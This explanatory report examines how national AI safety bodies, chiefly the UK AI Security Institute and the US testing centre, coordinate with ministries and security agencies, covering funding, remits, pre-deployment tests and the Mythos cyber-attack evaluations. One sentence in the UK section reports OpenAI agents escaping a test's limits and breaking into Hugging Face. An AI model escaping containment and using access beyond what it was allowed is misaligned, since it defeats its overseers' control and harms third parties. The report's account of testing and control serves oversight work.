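# How National AI Safety Bodies Work with Their Own Ministries and Security Agencies

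## What national AI safety bodies are and whom they must work with

A national AI safety body is a government organisation that tests advanced AI models and studies the risks they pose. It focuses mainly on frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Private companies build nearly all of them. The two best-known bodies are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and a small centre in the US Commerce Department that has had three names since 2023. Most of these bodies have no power to give orders, so any effect their findings have comes through ministries, security agencies, regulators and the companies themselves.

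Testing is the main work of national AI safety bodies. In a pre-deployment evaluation, outside testers examine a model before its developer releases it, usually under a voluntary agreement with the company. According to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), UK AISI tested in its early rounds whether a model could help with a cyberattack, had expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, or could act by itself in ways people would find hard to control, and whether users could bypass its safeguards.

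The AI Security Institute compared the hacking skills of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with those of closed models. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months. A cyber-defence agency can use this gap in its planning, as it is roughly the time between when a capability first appears at a company that can restrict it and when everyone can get it.

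The bodies also do their own research, for instance on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting), and draft guidance. In 2024 the US centre published a draft on how developers should manage misuse risk, and the Japanese institute mapped Japan's AI guidelines for business onto an American risk framework. The bodies advise their governments too, sometimes in public. UK AISI's directors, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026), sent *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* on 29 November 2026, and the Prime Minister's Office (2026) published it the next day.

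National AI safety bodies usually cannot license a model, block its release or fine its developer. The European Union's AI Office is the exception. It can request information from developers and apply sanctions, according to *AI Safety Institutes* (Variengien and Martinet, 2024). Elsewhere, a body that finds a model dangerous has to persuade the developer or another part of the state to act. Whether that is enough is now debated in Britain, where *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes UK AISI as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder.

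### How the institutes came about

The model for national AI safety bodies is British. In April 2023 the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million in funding. It was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and became the AI Safety Institute in November, around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues call these three institutes the "first wave".

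Other governments adapted the idea. Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre, and the EU put a safety unit inside its new regulator. By November 2024 nine countries and the EU had joined an international network of such bodies. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) previewed the network's first meeting. The encyclopedia article *Artificial intelligence safety institute* dates Canada's institute to November 2024 and France's to 31 January 2025.

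In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Associated Press reports in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. Neither government needed its legislature's approval for the 2025 renamings, because both bodies had been created by executive decision and could be redirected the same way.

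| Jurisdiction | Body | Parent ministry | Legal basis | Founded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Executive decision | November 2023 |
| United States | CAISSI, earlier CAISI and the US AI Safety Institute | Department of Commerce, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology | Executive decision | November 2023 |
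| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, through the Information-technology Promotion Agency | Executive decision | February 2024 |
| European Union | AI Office | European Commission | Commission decision; powers from the AI Act | 2024 |
| Canada | AI Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Executive decision | November 2024 |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | Ministry of Science and ICT, through a public research institute | Executive decision; AI Basic Act since January 2026 | November 2024 |
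| France | INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security | Prime minister's defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | Executive decision | January 2025 |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Executive decision | Announced November 2025 |

### What observers expected in 2024

The first studies of these institutes date from 2024, when the oldest was less than a year old. Those studies are now useful mainly as a record of what people then hoped the institutes would be.

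Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, used a definition of these institutes as safety-focused, state-backed, technocratic and domestic. Araujo and colleagues shared this view and thought the lack of regulatory powers was an advantage. They thought a small body of experts that allocated no budgets and enforced no rules could move quickly and stay out of political fights, while ministries and sector agencies made broader AI policy. They expected such a body to become the place in government where people understood the technology.

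They also thought that being part of the state had two advantages over being a private testing organisation. Companies would be more willing to give access to their models, since the government could resort to compulsion if they didn't cooperate voluntarily, and other agencies might share sensitive information. They hedged both claims with "may" or "likely", and the evidence on access was already mixed. Journalists had reported that some companies were not giving UK AISI the access it sought, which UK AISI denied.

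Classified work appears in this early literature mostly as an open problem. *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) summarised an expert workshop at Oxford whose questions and tradeoffs included coordinating with regulators and handling classified material. Critics at the time worried instead that the institutes would duplicate existing standards bodies or specialise too narrowly, and that they were too close to the industry they tested.

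The expectation that nobody would seek political control of a body without powers has held up worst, at least in Washington. In April 2026 the US centre got a new director and lost him within days. The Associated Press reported in November that his successor had resigned after a few months and that the centre still had no permanent leader.

### Why testing needs the rest of government

Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model would help somebody build a biological weapon. Testers can question the model, but grading its answers is harder. The model may recite textbook microbiology that sounds alarming but would not help anyone overcome the real obstacles, or it may solve a dull-looking laboratory problem that has stopped people who tried. To tell these cases apart, graders need to know where past weapons programmes got stuck and what current groups are attempting, and much of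 that knowledge is classified. Even the test itself, a list of the right questions with correct answers, could be dangerous, so whoever holds it needs cleared staff and secure computers.

Variengien and Martinet wrote in 2024 that some evaluations that bear on national security may be open only to government bodies with authority to handle sensitive information. Security agencies, in turn, depend on AI safety bodies. A defence laboratory, for example, may know a pathogen very well but have no access to an unreleased model and no engineers experienced in drawing out a model's full capabilities.

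Each partner has knowledge or powers that the safety body lacks. Defence laboratories, such as Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, understand biological and chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons establishments, which in the United States means the Department of Energy's national laboratories, have the nuclear expertise. Signals-intelligence and cyber-defence agencies (GCHQ and its National Cyber Security Centre in Britain, the National Security Agency in the United States) know which attacks hostile states already carry out, so they can judge whether a model adds anything to them. Police forces see how criminals use tools already on sale. Sector regulators know the banks, hospitals and power companies that would suffer an attack, and often have legal powers to make them prepare.

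The parent ministry houses the body, funds it and answers for it to parliament or the head of government. Funding varies widely. The Associated Press put the US centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. A testing body with so little money has a strong reason to use other organisations' laboratories.

Safety bodies must also work with the head of government's office, which can settle disputes between ministries and weigh a test result against trade, defence and foreign policy. It can also bring testing officials into its own staff. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (October 2026) relayed a report by the news website The Information that the Trump administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House.

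### The ordinary tools of coordination

Governments have a fairly standard kit for making separate bodies work together, and they have applied it to AI without much change.

A taskforce brings several agencies together to work on one subject, while each keeps its own staff and chain of command. The US centre, for example, has convened the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) since November 2024. A taskforce lets agencies pool expertise without moving budgets. Its weakness is that members can stop sending good people.

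A memorandum of understanding is a written agreement to cooperate, normally without legal force. It records who will share what, and how confidential it must be kept. UK AISI also signs these memoranda with companies, including one on research with Google DeepMind.

Seconded staff are officials on loan from one body to another. An intelligence officer who spends a year with the testers brings a security clearance, a sense of which questions matter, and contacts among former colleagues. Sometimes one person holds two posts. In September 2026 the British government appointed Jade Leung both vice-chair of UK AISI and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

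A joint team goes further by assigning people from several bodies to a single problem. Britain moved towards this on 12 October 2026, when AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced that UK AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and a ministry would jointly develop ways to respond to and contain incidents involving AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* noted that many details were still open.

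At a more senior level, ministers or their senior officials meet in an interministerial council to agree on policy and divide the work. The council can therefore commit whole departments, but it is too slow for a test that has to finish before a release date. Japan set up its institute under one such body, the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation.

Some governments also want a standing channel for warnings. In February 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security was planning an information-sharing centre where agencies and companies could share AI-related vulnerabilities and incident reports. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) quoted an official of the department's cyber agency who described the plan as a "pre-decisional memo" and knew of no launch date.

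A government can set up most of these arrangements without a new law, so they are quick to start but also easy to let lapse.

### Five questions for reading the cases

Organisation charts are a poor guide to how any of this works in practice. Five questions get closer.

1. Who gives access to the models? Usually the developer does, voluntarily, and access comes in grades. Testers may get only the finished product through an interface, or an earlier version without the final round of training, or a view of the model's internal workings. Variengien and Martinet warned that interface access alone may be too little for a thorough evaluation. A foreign government can also get in the way. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* recalled reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers pending a US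 review. Narayan said in October 2026 that UK AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

2. Who sees the results? The developer normally does, and perhaps the parent ministry, a security agency or a foreign partner. In 2024 UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and the US institute received the results. Wider sharing saves companies from repeating the same tests, but it also exposes their secrets to more people, and Araujo and colleagues thought this might make them reluctant.

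3. Who decides what happens next? Seldom the testers. The choice to delay a release, restrict its users or do nothing may lie with the company, a minister, a security agency or the head of government, and it may rest on considerations that no test measured.

4. Who may publish? A body that cannot compel anyone depends heavily on being heard, and both secrecy rules and political superiors can silence it. The US centre has stopped making its research public, according to the Associated Press, and in August 2026 Congress began to ask why.

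5. What does the law say? A statutory basis is a law that creates a body or fixes its duties, so that a minister or president cannot abolish or redirect it alone. A body can have that protection and still lack any power over companies, as South Korea's does. Other laws matter too, above all those on official secrets and commercial confidentiality, because they determine what a tester may tell a colleague in the next ministry.

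## The United Kingdom: an institute inside a ministry with close ties to the security agencies

UK AISI spent its first two and a half years in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), when it formed most of its ties to the security agencies. Andy Burnham abolished DSIT soon after he became prime minister in July 2026, and the official page *AI Security Institute* now lists the institute as part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government.

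### Structure, budget and legal footing

The government divided DSIT's work among three departments, according to the Cabinet Office fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (22 July 2026). The Cabinet Office took AI strategy, the civil service's use of AI, and UK AISI. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The culture department took telecoms, online safety and disinformation. Burnham also created an AI Taskforce, inside a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, to drive AI strategy across government. Ollie Ilott leads it, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

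Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, attends Cabinet and holds his post jointly in the Cabinet Office and the business department, as Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reported. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* reported that AI regulation went to the business department. The people who test models therefore work in a different ministry from the people who would draft rules for their developers, but both groups share Narayan as a minister.

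The institute gained a place nearer the prime minister, but its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, was unhappy with the upheaval and warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, called the decision "a big mistake". Downing Street responded, Raconteur reported, that technology would do more for economic growth inside the larger departments.

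UK AISI has no statutory basis, so Burnham could move it, and a later prime minister could close it, without a new law. MPs have also had trouble reaching it. In September, Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained to the institute's director that a July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The date the institute then offered fell in a parliamentary recess. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, wrote that this was no way for a public institution to work with Parliament.

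Money has been less of a problem. According to the AI Security Institute's *About*, a page that dates from before the move, the institute had £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing, and more than £15 million in grants for outside researchers. Mint's *AI oversight* put the government's 2025 commitment at £240 million, which would last a little over three and a half years at £66 million a year. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that in October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million and set aside £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab. The £120 million equals almost two years of the existing budget, but its effect on annual spending depends on how many years it covers.

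The institute has no right to see models and relies on developers to grant access voluntarily. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, Mythos 5.1. According to The Indian Express, UK AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to it. When the Liberal Democrat leader Ed Davey raised the report in the Commons, Burnham replied only that AI posed risks to national security and might also help to reduce them. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reported a Cabinet Office spokesperson's response that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before, ahead of its public release.

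Narayan confirmed in October that the institute was testing the newest models, and added that a country reliant on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A British statute could require companies that sell in Britain to submit their models, but it could not override an American instruction to keep those models in the United States.

### The change of name and remit in 2025

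Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, which he listed as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle explained that the staff were scientists and should not decide what counts as discrimination.

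It is hard to tell how much work the institute gave up. Kyle said in the same announcement that its work "won't change". Ten days later, he wrote in a statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had. If he was right, the government dropped very little and was mainly telling the public and other departments what not to expect from the institute.

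The possibility that people might lose control of AI systems remained a concern after the institute put "security" in its name. Kyle said in Munich that the researchers wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and his statement to Parliament repeated a warning from the *International AI Safety Report* that risks may come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. In 2026 the institute's research areas also still included some social questions, including the use of AI to influence people's views and the resilience of society as AI spreads through critical sectors.

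The additions are easier to identify, and most of them are partnerships.

The most concrete was a criminal misuse team, which the institute runs jointly with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. One of its first subjects was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse, and DSIT said the team would look for ways to stop offenders from using the technology. The team's research can lead to new law fairly directly, since the Home Office can propose criminal offences. The first such offence did not come from the team's work, because the government had announced its plan to ban AI tools optimised for making these images earlier in the same month, before the team existed.

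A second partner is the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research organisation, which was to help assess the risks of frontier models. The institute also works with the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), a government-backed research programme. It works too with GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, including AI security.

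Kyle's statement to Parliament did not set out the terms of these partnerships. He said that the institute would test models from any country, open or closed, and share its research with allies, but not which officials at the partner bodies would see a test result or who could stop its publication. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes an institute that publishes research and also helps the security agencies identify and prepare for threats. Outsiders can judge the published research, but what they know about the security work comes almost entirely from what ministers and officials choose to mention.

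### Harms outside the remit

The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the AI industry, objected to the UK institute's partnership with the defence laboratory. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, it interpreted the partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards the use of frontier AI in defence and national security. It argued that such systems would themselves endanger national security because they have cyber vulnerabilities. On this view, a body that helps the defence establishment study AI may also make it easier for it to adopt AI, and may then be badly placed to say that a system is unfit for the job.

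Defending the change, a government spokesperson told the trade publication SC UK (*More Than a Name*) that the mandate was now "crystal clear" and put the institute where the British public expected it to be. The argument for focus is reasonable for a body of this size, because testing whether a model can help to make a pathogen takes different skills from testing whether it treats job applicants fairly.

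It leaves open who deals with unfair treatment of job applicants. In February 2025 Kyle said that his department covered bias elsewhere. DSIT had a Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supported technical and social remedies for discrimination by AI systems, and a programme on AI assurance, meaning methods for checking that a system is safe and responsible to use. Neither was a regulator, and Burnham abolished the department seventeen months later. When the Cabinet Office explained where DSIT's duties would go, it said who would take over online safety and disinformation but did not mention bias. The work may well continue, but Kyle's answer relied on one department having both the institute and the other programmes, and no department has both now.

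### Officials with two jobs

For about a year, the institute also had unusually good personal connections to the security agencies through its interim director, Adam Beaumont. He had been chief AI officer at GCHQ before he took the post in September 2025, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. A director with that background knows which intelligence teams could use a finding and whom to contact about it.

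The institute also had a link to Downing Street through Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, who became the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025. Under the terms in *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025), she divided her time between Number 10 and the institute and reported directly to the prime minister and the science secretary. She could therefore tell the prime minister about a worrying test result without first going through the ministry, and she would understand how her colleagues had obtained it.

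Leung's duties could have conflicted. She had to report on AI's dangers, and as adviser she was also supposed to help Britain gain from the technology, work that the government tied to economic growth. There is no sign that a conflict occurred, but the institute's independence relied partly on her judgement.

Neither official still holds these posts. By September 2026 Henry de Zoete was director, and by late November he shared the role with Nate Burnikell. Leung left both of her full-time jobs at the end of September for personal reasons. She is now vice-chair and Taskforce adviser, and has a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The Cabinet Office said that the prime minister would get a new AI adviser "in due course" and did not name a new chief technology officer. Leung's new roles preserve some of the connection between the testers and the prime minister's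 staff, but it is no longer daily.

The institute's staff also have close links to industry. Leung previously led the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. This experience helps the institute examine models competently, but it is also why some critics have found the institute too close to the companies.

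### What became of the Mythos results

The clearest case of a test result moving through the British government involves Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026. UK AISI tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April and in 6 of 10 in a second evaluation in May.

A long chain of steps is harder than a set of separate puzzles because one failure can end the whole attempt. If every step were equally hard and the model got no second try, a model that succeeded at each step 95% of the time would finish all 32 steps in about one attempt in five (0.95^32 ≈ 0.19). Finishing 3 attempts in 10 would require about 96% reliability per step, and finishing 6 in 10 about 98%. Real attempts allow retries, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how a small improvement at each step can double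 the rate of complete attacks. Ten attempts is also a small sample, and luck alone could account for a good part of the difference between April and May.

The institute qualified its results in April. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that testers had told the model explicitly what to do and had given it access to the system under controlled conditions. The results were therefore evidence of what the model could do for a determined user who already had access, but much weaker evidence of how a criminal would fare against a company with an alert security team. The institute also found that the model performed better with more computing resources, so the scores were not an upper limit.

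On 15 April, about a week after Anthropic's announcement, the science secretary, Liz Kendall, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, sent an open letter to business leaders. The letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), reported the institute's finding that Mythos was substantially better at cyber offence than any model it had assessed before. Jarvis held his post in both the Cabinet Office and the Home Office, so by then the finding had reached ministers in at least three departments.

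The ministers also told firms that, according to UK AISI, the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, down from an earlier figure of eight. That means growing eightfold in a year instead of nearly threefold. But the ministers had stretched the finding a little. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* explains that the institute measured the length of the cyber tasks that AI could complete on its own. A model that can handle a task eight times as long is a serious matter for defenders, but it is not necessarily eight times as capable in general, or even eight times as dangerous.

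Kendall and Jarvis then asked company boards to discuss cyber risk regularly and rehearse for a serious incident. They asked companies to get Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protections such as up-to-date software and backups. They also asked them to follow the NCSC's advice and join its free Early Warning service, which alerts organisations to possible attacks. The ministers acknowledged that the government already recommended these measures against ordinary attacks, but the test result gave them a reason to repeat the advice more urgently.

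The NCSC's role in this episode is the least clear. The ministers referred firms to its guidance, which was how they meant the finding to have practical effect. They did not say whether the NCSC's experts had seen the detailed results before the letter went out, or whether those experts had changed any guidance because of them. The letter also cannot show whether any company improved its defences.

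Reactions elsewhere are just as hard to trace to the institute. The Record reported that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, had warned of systemic cyber risks, but he may have been responding to Anthropic's own dramatic claims. The security technologist Bruce Schneier thought that early claims about Mythos risked overstating the immediate threat, since similar warnings had accompanied earlier AI tools, but that organisations should still use the occasion to reassess their defences.

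The larger measures in the letter did not result from the Mythos test. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was already before Parliament. Kendall and Jarvis said that a National Cyber Action Plan would appear "shortly". At the end of November, the government planned to publish it on 9 December, nearly eight months after the letter. By then an attack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and Burnham said there was evidence that the attackers had used AI.

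### The frontier AI bill that has not come

In *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, a May 2026 press release about a cooperation agreement, the government claimed that UK AISI's research "continues to inform UK policymaking". Transformer judged in July that UK AISI appeared to have more influence across government than its American counterpart, citing the institute's contribution to regulatory regimes, its work with the NCSC, and the posts that Leung and Beaumont then held.

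Legislation is a demanding test of the claim, but the institute's founders set it themselves. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the government said that the first step was to understand what advanced models could do, which would "then inform our regulatory framework". The Labour Party went further in its 2024 manifesto, promising binding regulation for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. More than a year after the election, no bill had appeared. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an opinion article, attributed the delay to competing priorities.

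The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill either. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, had already asked Narayan whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were enough. In the same House of Commons letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what developers had to report after an incident like the one in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

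The best evidence for the institute's influence came on 30 November, when Burnham quoted De Zoete and Burnikell to the Liaison Committee, which brings together the chairs of the Commons committees. The pair had written to him that present safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. He read out their main conclusion, that they believed AI capabilities could, on the current course, advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. He included their caveat that they "remain highly uncertain", as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported.

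He had also asked the institute to publish the letter, so in this case a political superior helped the testers' warning reach more people. The same day he announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the recent Budget had put a further £500 million into testing frontier models, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

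The announcement contained no frontier AI bill. Burnham instead sought an international agreement, during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, to let independent experts check how developers manage risk and to have developers report incidents quickly. In the meantime he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation. He did promise to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which places duties on the likely victims of AI-assisted attacks rather than on model developers. Providers of essential services such as energy and water, along with data centres and managed IT companies, will have to report serious attacks within 24 hours and will face tougher fines if they fail to meet their duties.

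The institute has plainly affected what the prime minister talks about and probably where some of the money goes, and its private advice may have had more influence than outsiders can see. Its evidence has not yet led to a legal duty on any frontier developer, but a government can accept all of that evidence and still prefer an international route. In September, a Cabinet Office spokesperson explained that preference by saying that the risks do not stop at borders and that no country can tackle them alone.

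Opinions differ on whether UK AISI should enforce such a duty if one is introduced. The writer in LabourList wanted Parliament to outlaw the pursuit of superintelligence and make the institute the regulator, because it already has the technical expertise. The case against, which Araujo and colleagues made in 2024, is that a body without powers can stay out of political fights. Developers might also show less to testers who could fine them, although Anthropic's decision over Mythos 5.1 suggests that their goodwill has limits even when testers cannot fine them. Burnham's reorganisation has made the choice harder. A single regulator would need the institute's expertise from the Cabinet Office, the policy on AI regulation from the business department and the powers over online safety from the culture department, and ministers would first have to agree which of the three should house it.

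## The United States to May 2026: a testing centre inside the Commerce Department

The American government put its testers further from the head of government than the British did. In November 2023, at President Biden's direction, the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency that develops measurement methods and helps industry write voluntary standards. NIST does not regulate companies, and it cannot instruct the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies or any other part of government that might need to act on a test result.

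### What NIST could offer and what it lacked

Placing the institute within NIST made sense if the main problem with AI safety was that nobody could measure it well. NIST (2024) quoted its director at the time, Laurie Locascio, as saying that the institute's new leaders would help "establish the measurement science" for safe and trustworthy AI. NIST had worked on measurement for more than a century and could lend the institute a scientific reputation that it had not yet had time to earn.

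NIST's lack of power probably helped with companies too, since it could not fine a developer that showed it a dangerous flaw. Under its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, the institute reached agreements to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release (Insurance Journal, 2025). The institute could only ask developers to cooperate, but Biden's 2023 executive order required those with the largest models to share certain safety results with the government. The order did this by invoking the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence (Goldman, 2026).

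The centre's reputation seems to have held up. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* credits it with rigorous evaluations and strong credibility in industry and government. Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator, called NIST's experts a "trusted resource" for American AI companies. Both were arguing for the centre to do more, so they had reason to praise it. But Transformer, which is much more critical of the centre's influence, also describes its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI.

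The centre's expertise did not give it authority. Transformer points out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to it. If its testers conclude that a model is dangerous, they can tell the Defense Department, but they cannot stop the department from buying it.

The Washington Post found in 2024 that NIST was short of staff in important technical fields and that many of its buildings in Maryland and Colorado were below acceptable standards, according to Goldman. Transformer put the centre's own funds for 2026 at about $15 million, counting both its yearly allocation and a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising technology.

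### The TRAINS Taskforce

The institute could invite other agencies to work with it but could not command them. On 20 November 2024 it announced the TRAINS Taskforce, which it would chair, to carry out a recent presidential memorandum on AI and national security. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the taskforce's subjects as nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

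The founding members covered most of that ground:

- The Commerce Department took part through the institute.
- The Defense Department brought its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the National Security Agency (NSA).
- The Department of Energy brought ten national laboratories.
- The Department of Homeland Security brought its cyber-defence arm, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).
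- The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which belong to the health department, supplied biomedical knowledge.

The laboratories were the largest group. The Department of Energy's 2024 version of the announcement names them, including Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three that design and maintain American nuclear weapons.

TRAINS members agreed to lend experts and equipment, develop new tests together, assess risks jointly and hold red-teaming exercises, in which specialists act as attackers. The announcement mentioned no common budget and gave the chair no power to assign work. Laboratory directors answer to the energy secretary, so a request from the secretary would take priority over a TRAINS exercise if the two conflicted.

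By May 2026, people from more than ten agencies were taking part, according to a note that NIST added to the announcement. NIST did not name the new agencies. Five weeks earlier, in a presentation on its AI work, NIST (2026) had listed only the founding bodies as "current members". Several agencies may have joined in between, or the earlier list may have been out of date. Counting differently does not easily explain the gap, because even with the NSA and CISA counted separately from their departments, the founding list reaches ten only if the laboratories are counted too.

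The number of joint tests would be a better measure of cooperation than the number of members, but NIST gave no figure for joint tests in the note or the presentation.

### A new name and seventeen tasks

The institute had a difficult start under President Trump. Kelly left in February 2025. The legal publication Lawfare reported that Trump announced plans the same month to dismiss 497 NIST employees who were still on probation. Probation usually covers a federal employee's first year, and most of the institute's staff were still in theirs (Fortune, 2025). The young institute was therefore unusually exposed to the cut, although it was not formally about AI.

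The AI Safety Institute survived, and in June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", though the institute had never had the power to regulate anyone. His new remit kept most of its work. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* said the centre would make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for "demonstrable risks" such as help with cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. It would stay in NIST and keep working with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies.

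Lutnick's additions included assessing adversaries' AI systems, looking for hidden backdoors in them and following international competition. He also told the centre to represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. That duty could conflict with testing, because officials who argue abroad that American models need little regulation may find it harder to announce at home that one of them is dangerous.

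Lutnick also named the centre industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing. This was useful to companies that did not want several agencies asking for the same model. But a commerce secretary can direct only his own department, so Lutnick could not stop the NSA or the Pentagon from making separate arrangements with a developer. The remit also gave the centre the lead only on unclassified evaluations, and Lutnick did not say who would lead the classified ones.

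The White House published its AI Action Plan the following month. The centre counted seventeen tasks for itself in the plan, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. They covered security research, national security tests, measurement methods, voluntary standards, coordination between agencies and the analysis of global competition. Among other things, the centre was to build and maintain tests related to national security, help federal agencies run their own evaluations, and study whether Chinese models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's talking points and, "as appropriate", publish the results. It was also to help the defence department, the intelligence agencies and the National Security Council write security standards for AI data centres.

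These tasks gave the centre a good reason to contact other agencies but did not oblige those agencies to cooperate. Funding was also limited, with $15 million for seventeen tasks, or an average of less than $900,000 each. According to Goldman, the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, judged in 2026 that the centre lacked appropriate funding and lagged behind its foreign peers.

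### How an evaluation runs

The centre has no right to demand a model, so it first needs an agreement with the developer. According to NIST's March presentation, its memoranda of understanding with developers give testers privileged access before and after release, and the testers share their results with the developer in confidence. The company also waives its terms of service, which would normally forbid users to "jailbreak" a model, or trick it into ignoring its safeguards.

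On 5 May 2026 the centre announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their older agreements to fit the Action Plan. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, all five major American frontier developers were now taking part. xAI's agreement was the most striking, because Elon Musk's companies had stayed out when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta signed up in early 2024 to help the institute with its guidelines.

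Next the developer supplies the model, often with its safeguards weakened or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The ordinary version is of limited use for measuring danger because, if it refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the tester cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or its safeguards blocked the answer. The difference matters because someone may later jailbreak or steal the model. Testing both versions lets the tester assess the model's knowledge and its safeguards separately.

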